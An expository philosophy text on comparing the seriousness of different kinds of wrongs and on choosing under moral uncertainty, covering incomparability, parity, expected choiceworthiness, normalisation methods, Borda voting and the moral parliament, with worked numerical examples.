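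## Comparing wrongs across values and moral views

Comparing wrongs from different situations requires an exchange rate, for instance between sweets and lives. This rate is harder to find when the wrongs are of different kinds, such as a lie, an injury and an unfair share. An agent who doesn't know which moral view is true has a similar problem, because two views may disagree about how wrong an action is and have no common unit for measuring wrongness.

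### A lie, an injury and an unfair share

Two wrongs are *incomparable* in seriousness if no comparative relation holds between them. People usually assume there are only three such relations: the first wrong is more serious, the second is, or they are equally serious. The best-known argument that there can be cases where none of the three holds is the *small-improvement argument*. Philosophers usually apply it to goods, such as two careers, one of which then becomes slightly better paid, but it works equally well for wrongs.

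Suppose someone can avoid an awkward evening either by telling a friend a hurtful lie or by keeping £50 of the friend's share of a prize they won together.

1. Neither the lie nor the £50 unfair share is more seriously wrong than the other.
2. Keeping £51 too much is more seriously wrong than keeping £50 too much.
3. Keeping £51 too much is not more seriously wrong than the lie.
4. If the lie and the £50 share were equally serious, anything more serious than the £50 share would also be more serious than the lie.
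5. The lie and the £50 share are therefore not equally serious, and none of the three relations holds.

The second and fourth premises are hard to deny. The other two rest on a failure to find any difference, which may only reflect ignorance. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more sweets still can't tell after one more sweet goes into one of them, yet the numbers of sweets are comparable. A defender of the argument can reply that the sweets can be counted, whereas someone who knows everything about the lie and the prize has nothing left to find out. But that person might still have missed a moral fact. John Broome suggested another explanation, that such comparisons are vague, so that "more serious" has no sharp boundary. The argument is therefore inconclusive, although it shows that people's actual judgements don't fit a single exact scale.

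The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that the three usual relations can all fail to hold between two things, but argues that the two may still be comparable through a fourth, which she calls *parity*. Applied to this case, her argument starts with keeping one penny too much, which is clearly less serious than the lie, and adds a penny at a time until it reaches the £50 share. If a single penny can never make a comparable pair incomparable, the lie must still be comparable with the £50 share. Since none of the usual relations holds between them, a fourth must. The weak point is the claim about the penny, which resembles the claim that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

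Parity and incomparability have the same consequence for measurement. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so giving every wrong a single number would imply that, of any two wrongs, either one is worse or they are equally bad.

One can still measure less ambitiously. The table gives three actions separate scores for each kind of wrong:

| Action | Deception | Injury | Unfairness |
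|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One option is to report the separate scores without combining them. The scores still give a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs but not others. Q is more serious than P because it scores higher on two counts and the same on the third, but R cannot be ranked against either.

We can rank more pairs by using a range of admissible weights. Suppose a point of deception or unfairness counts for 1, and a point of injury for anything from 1 to 4. P then totals 5, Q totals 7, and R totals between 3 and 9. Q is more serious than P at every weight, while R could be more or less serious than either, depending on the weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. If we conclude on further reflection that a point of injury must count for at least 4, R totals at least 9 and is the most serious of the three.

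An agent with such a measure can rule out Q whenever P is available. But an agent who plans to do P and makes one decision at a time might switch to R and then to Q. Neither switch is to an option that ranks as worse than the current plan, yet Q is a worse wrong than P. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one already given up.

In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka argues that the intuitions that let us rank duties also give us rough measures of their strength. He gives murder "more than ten times" the weight of promise-breaking. This figure is only a lower limit, so it is compatible with a range of weights and counts only against the claim that there is no exchange rate.

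MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, similarly distinguish mild from radical incomparability. In their example of mild incomparability, taken from Joseph Raz, becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but there may be no ranking between becoming an excellent clarinettist and an excellent philosopher. On a radical view, no gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. If the wellbeing of different people were radically incomparable, saving a hundred lives would not rank above preventing somebody else's headache. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find such views implausible, which seems right.

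They also describe Rebecca, who is evenly divided between two theories of what makes a life go well. One values only pleasure and the other only self-realisation, a pair that James Hudson had listed as obviously impossible to compare. Rebecca can choose a life of pleasure, a life of self-realisation, or a middle path with nearly as much of each. Suppose each extreme life contains 100 units of one good and none of the other, and the middle path contains 99 units of both. The middle path then has the highest expected value unless a unit of one good is worth at least 99 units of the other, so Rebecca needs only a very rough comparison to choose.

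### Doubt about the moral view itself

Rebecca is unsure about theories rather than facts. Hurka reports an argument by Andrew Sepielli about the same kind of doubt in morality. In it, an agent must choose between two acts, one slightly wrong according to one moral view and the other massively wrong according to a second view. Sepielli holds that the agent should avoid the massive wrong even if the first view is somewhat more likely to be true, so the seriousness of each wrong must count as well as the probability of each view.

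MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord support this with a version of Jill's choice between drugs. Susan is evenly divided over whether chimpanzees' welfare matters morally. One option is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. They think Susan should take the third option, even though she is certain it is wrong.

Their general rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is how strongly that view's reasons support it, all things considered. The agent multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each view by their *credence* in that view, which is how probable they think it is, and adds up the results. If wrongness is the shortfall from the most choiceworthy option, the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness also has the lowest expected wrongness.

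We can sensibly assign a probability to a moral theory and multiply by it, even if the theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. We can do the same in mathematics. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. People also may not know whether their doubt is moral or factual. Someone unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether the doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it would be bizarre if the right choice of dinner depended on finding out.

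The rule has some trouble with permissions. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. If he is right, not giving is wrong, and if he is mistaken, either choice is permissible. Even the slightest credence in his view then seems enough to decide in favour of giving. The three philosophers reply that the agent should also have some credence in the view that spending the money on oneself is the *most* choiceworthy option, because of one's own interests. They can reply this way only because choiceworthiness includes reasons that a scale of wrongness leaves out.

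Suppose an agent has three options and a credence of 0.6 in view 1 and 0.4 in view 2. For the last column, each view's scores are first divided by the range between its best and worst options.

| Option | Wrongness on view 1 | Wrongness on view 2 | Expected wrongness, raw | Expected wrongness, range-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 41.2 | 1 |

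B is much better than A on the raw scores, because the agent accepts a 60 per cent chance of a trivial wrong to avoid a 40 per cent chance of a large one. A is better on the normalised scores. Which ranking is right depends on whether a score of 1 means the same thing on both views.

### Whether two views can share a unit

A moral view that ranks gambles consistently can fix an interval scale for choiceworthiness, but not the size of its unit. Dividing all of view 2's scores by 100 would change none of its judgements, but it would reduce A's expected wrongness from 20 to 0.2, making A better than B. A is better whenever a unit on view 2 is worth less than 0.03 units on view 1, and neither view determines how the two units compare.

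Even closely related theories can be hard to match. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, while *prioritarians* give extra weight to the wellbeing of people who have less. MacAskill and his co-authors consider a drug that gives a person nine more years of life, which adds 9 units of value on the utilitarian theory. They compare this with a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its total years. For someone aged 16, the drug adds √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian units. For someone aged 64, it adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal about 16.5 utilitarian units. If the theories are matched by the value of saving a life, the exchange rate therefore depends on the patient's age.

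In other cases the match seems obvious. Suppose two utilitarian theories agree about humans, but only one of them also counts animals. Someone who switches to the theory that counts animals will naturally think that animals matter more than before, not that humans matter less. Statements such as "Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, but now she thinks it's outrageous" also make sense, and they compare one moral view with another.

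MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject the claim that stakes can never be compared across moral theories. They think two theories can agree on every ratio of value differences between options and still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose someone who cares more about family than about strangers comes to believe that everyone matters equally. She might decide that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. The two resulting theories rank all options alike, but more is at stake on the second. This account explains well how a person's convictions change, but it helps much less with two theories that nobody has moved between. The agent then has to spread credence over many possible exchange rates.

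In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) suggests using the agent's desires as the common unit. Each option would be scored by how much the agent would desire it, supposing that a theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory gives it. In one example, a lottery winner is 40 per cent confident in an impartial theory that scores a malaria charity at 1,000 and the winner's family at 10, and 60 per cent confident in a theory that scores them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the family's is 40, so the less probable theory determines the choice. If the scores instead measured the strength of the winner's desires, they would share a unit, and a theory couldn't dominate merely because its numbers were large.

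That no longer measures wrongness, though it may be a good account of rational choice. The desires reflect a compromise between moral commitment and self-interest, as Makins intends, so two people with the same options and credences could get different scores because one of them cares less about morality.

### Giving each view an equal say

Lockhart proposed the *principle of equity among moral theories*. In each situation, the agent treats every view's best option as equally right and every view's worst option as equally wrong, except for views that rank all the options equally. The range-normalised column follows this principle. Lockhart defended the principle by comparing moral views to voters, whose votes count equally however strongly they feel.

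*Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli 2013) makes four objections. The first is that the ranking of two options depends on which other options are available. Adding an option D with a wrongness of 4 on view 1 and 60 on view 2 doubles view 1's range, so B's expected wrongness falls to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. A's stays at 0.2, so B becomes the better choice, even though D is worse than B on both views.

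The same change illustrates the second objection, that the comparisons are inconsistent. One unit on view 1 equaled 50 units on view 2 before D became available, but only 25 afterwards.

Sepielli's third objection is that the principle can recommend a series of actions that is worse than another on every view. Suppose the agent first chooses between A and B alone, and then faces a separate choice:

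| Option | Wrongness on view 1 | Wrongness on view 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | 0 | 50 |
| First choice: B | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice: E | 0 | 10 |
| Second choice: F | 10 | 0 |
| Second choice: G | 100 | 10 |

The principle selects A over B, because A has an expected wrongness of 0.4 and B has 0.6. It then selects F over E, because F has an expected wrongness of 0.06 and E has 0.4. If wrongs add up, A and F together have a wrongness of 10 on view 1 and 50 on view 2. Choosing B and E would have given a wrongness of 1 on view 1 and 10 on view 2.

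Finally, Sepielli calls the principle arbitrary. One could just as well equalise the difference between the best option and the average one.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that Lockhart gave no good reason for using the range, and propose equalising the variance instead. The variance is the average of the squared differences between a view's scores and their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation makes the variances equal. In the original example, the standard deviations are about 0.82 and 40.8. The second is 50 times the first, as with the ranges, so A again ranks first.

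The two methods give different results when one view puts most options at the extremes and another puts most in the middle. Suppose there are ten options. On view 3, five score 0 and five score 1. On view 4, one scores 0, eight score 50 and one scores 100. Equalizing the ranges makes the gap between right and wrong on view 3 as large as the gap between the best and worst options on view 4, while equalizing the variances makes it less than half as large.

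An agent might have 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible score is for forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If the two views' scores have equal ranges over all conceivable options, one lie is as wrong on the first view as forcing all those people to live in agony is on the second. She then mustn't lie even to save her family from a murderer.

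The main argument for variance is that a view that scores every option the same has no influence on any choice, so a view's influence depends on how far its scores are from uniform. The closest uniform scores to View 1's 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 1. If the scores are treated as coordinates, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. For View 2, the closest uniform scores are 50, 50 and 50, and the distance is about 70.7. Since this distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, equal influence requires equal variance. A second argument, based on how much each view would gain if the agent's credence in it rose slightly, leads to the same result.

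This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but not the other charges. When two views disagree about which of two options is better, equalising the variance or the range always favours the more probable view, because the gap between the better and worse option is then the same size on both views. So neither method takes account of seriousness in Sepielli's original case of a slight wrong and a massive one. Equalising the variance also selects A and F in the two choices above.

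MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that they recommend the method only for views with no common unit. In that case there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one view than on the other, so the method can't get the comparison wrong. They concede that treating views equally would be a poor way to discover how they really compare, since theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. They also consider equalising the variance over all conceivable options, which would fix the exchange rate between views permanently, but nobody could calculate it. Their defence is reasonable but limited, and it makes the method a last resort.

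### A tilt towards deontology

Hurka's mixed view of seriousness affects these choices too. Consider an agent who can kill one person to save five and is unsure whether consequentialism or deontology is true. If consequentialism is true and the agent refuses, the one life spared is subtracted in full from the five lost, so the wrong is 5 − 1 = 4. If deontology is true and the agent kills, the mixed view subtracts only part of the good done from the seriousness of the killing. Hurka observes that this puts a "kind of thumb on the deontological side of the scale".

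We can calculate the size of this bias. Suppose, as before, that killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty, that the mixed view has a weight of one half, and that a life counts for 1 on both views. The last two columns give the credence in consequentialism above which killing has lower expected wrongness than not killing.

| Lives saved | Wrong of refusing, if consequentialism is true | Wrong of killing, by gap | Wrong of killing, mixed | Credence needed, by gap | Credence needed, mixed |
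|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 4 | 15 | 17.5 | 79% | 81% |
| Nineteen | 18 | 1 | 10.5 | 5% | 37% |

With five lives at stake, the mixed view makes little difference, because the duty not to kill is so strong that the agent needs to be very confident in consequentialism either way. With nineteen, it makes a large difference. With twenty, killing is not wrong on either view, so the credence needed in consequentialism drops from 37 per cent to zero.

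Hurka thinks some people will share the intuition that we should take more care to avoid the deontological wrong, but he doesn't claim that everyone will, or that his view best explains it. The tilt is a doubtful merit. He arrived at the mixed view mainly by asking how much guilt and blame a wrong calls for. When nineteen lives are at stake, the deontologist's reasons against killing outweigh the reasons for it by only one life. An agent who is still deciding should arguably weigh those reasons, which gives the 5 per cent figure, and consider the extra seriousness only when judging the action afterwards.

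### Methods that need no common unit

Some moral views don't even order actions from better to worse. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which don't indicate how much worse it is to break one than another, or rank actions by how well they comply. An agent who takes such a view seriously needs a method that doesn't depend on scores.

**Following the most credible view** is the simplest method. In the original example it selects A, because the agent has more credence in view 1. It ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how one counts views. Suppose the agent realises that view 1 is two theories, with a credence of 0.3 each, that differ only in other cases. View 2 is now the most credible at 0.4, so the method selects B.

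Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, count two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this divides credence into very small amounts. A person might have a credence of 2 per cent in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Under the method, this person should act as a utilitarian, even in a choice where the utilitarian option is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

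One can avoid the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. But under this rule Susan would never choose the option that is slightly wrong on both views, which is the most sensible way to hedge.

In **voting** by the *Borda rule*, an option's score on a view is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by the credence in that view and adds the results. For the original three options, A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, B gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and C gets −2. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the rule for views that only rank options, because it takes account of every place in the ranking.

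Its main drawback is that it counts the places between two options and ignores the size of the difference. Suppose we add an option H that scores 1.5 on view 1 and 25 on view 2. H is worse than B on both views, so nobody should choose it. Adding it still changes the winner, because H ranks above A on view 2 and the totals become 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B.

Duplicates cause similar trouble, since flicking a switch left and flicking it right might count as two options. The three philosophers solve that problem by giving each option a size and dividing that size when the option is split. This doesn't help with H, because H is a different action. They accept that the result depends on the options available and think other approaches are worse.

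**A moral parliament**, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, replaces voting on one choice with bargaining over many. The agent imagines that each moral view has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and that delegates can trade votes. To keep a majority from winning everything, the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of success equaled its share of the vote.

Suppose the parliament must choose between A and B, and also between J and K. J has a wrongness of 0 on view 1 and 1 on view 2, while K has a wrongness of 50 on view 1 and 0 on view 2. Without a deal, each side's expected total wrongness on its own scale is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 50 = 20.4 for view 1's delegates and 0.6 × 50 + 0.6 × 1 = 30.6 for view 2's. If everyone votes for B and J, each side's total falls to 1. Both sides can see that they benefit from this deal without comparing a unit of wrongness on one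 view with a unit on the other.

The parliament therefore takes some account of what matters most on each view, which the simpler methods can't do. But its advice depends on which choices are on the agenda and how the delegates bargain. If the choice between J and K never arises, view 1's delegates have no reason to give up A. A real agent would also have to predict how an imaginary negotiation would end, and would learn only which option to take, not how wrong that option is.
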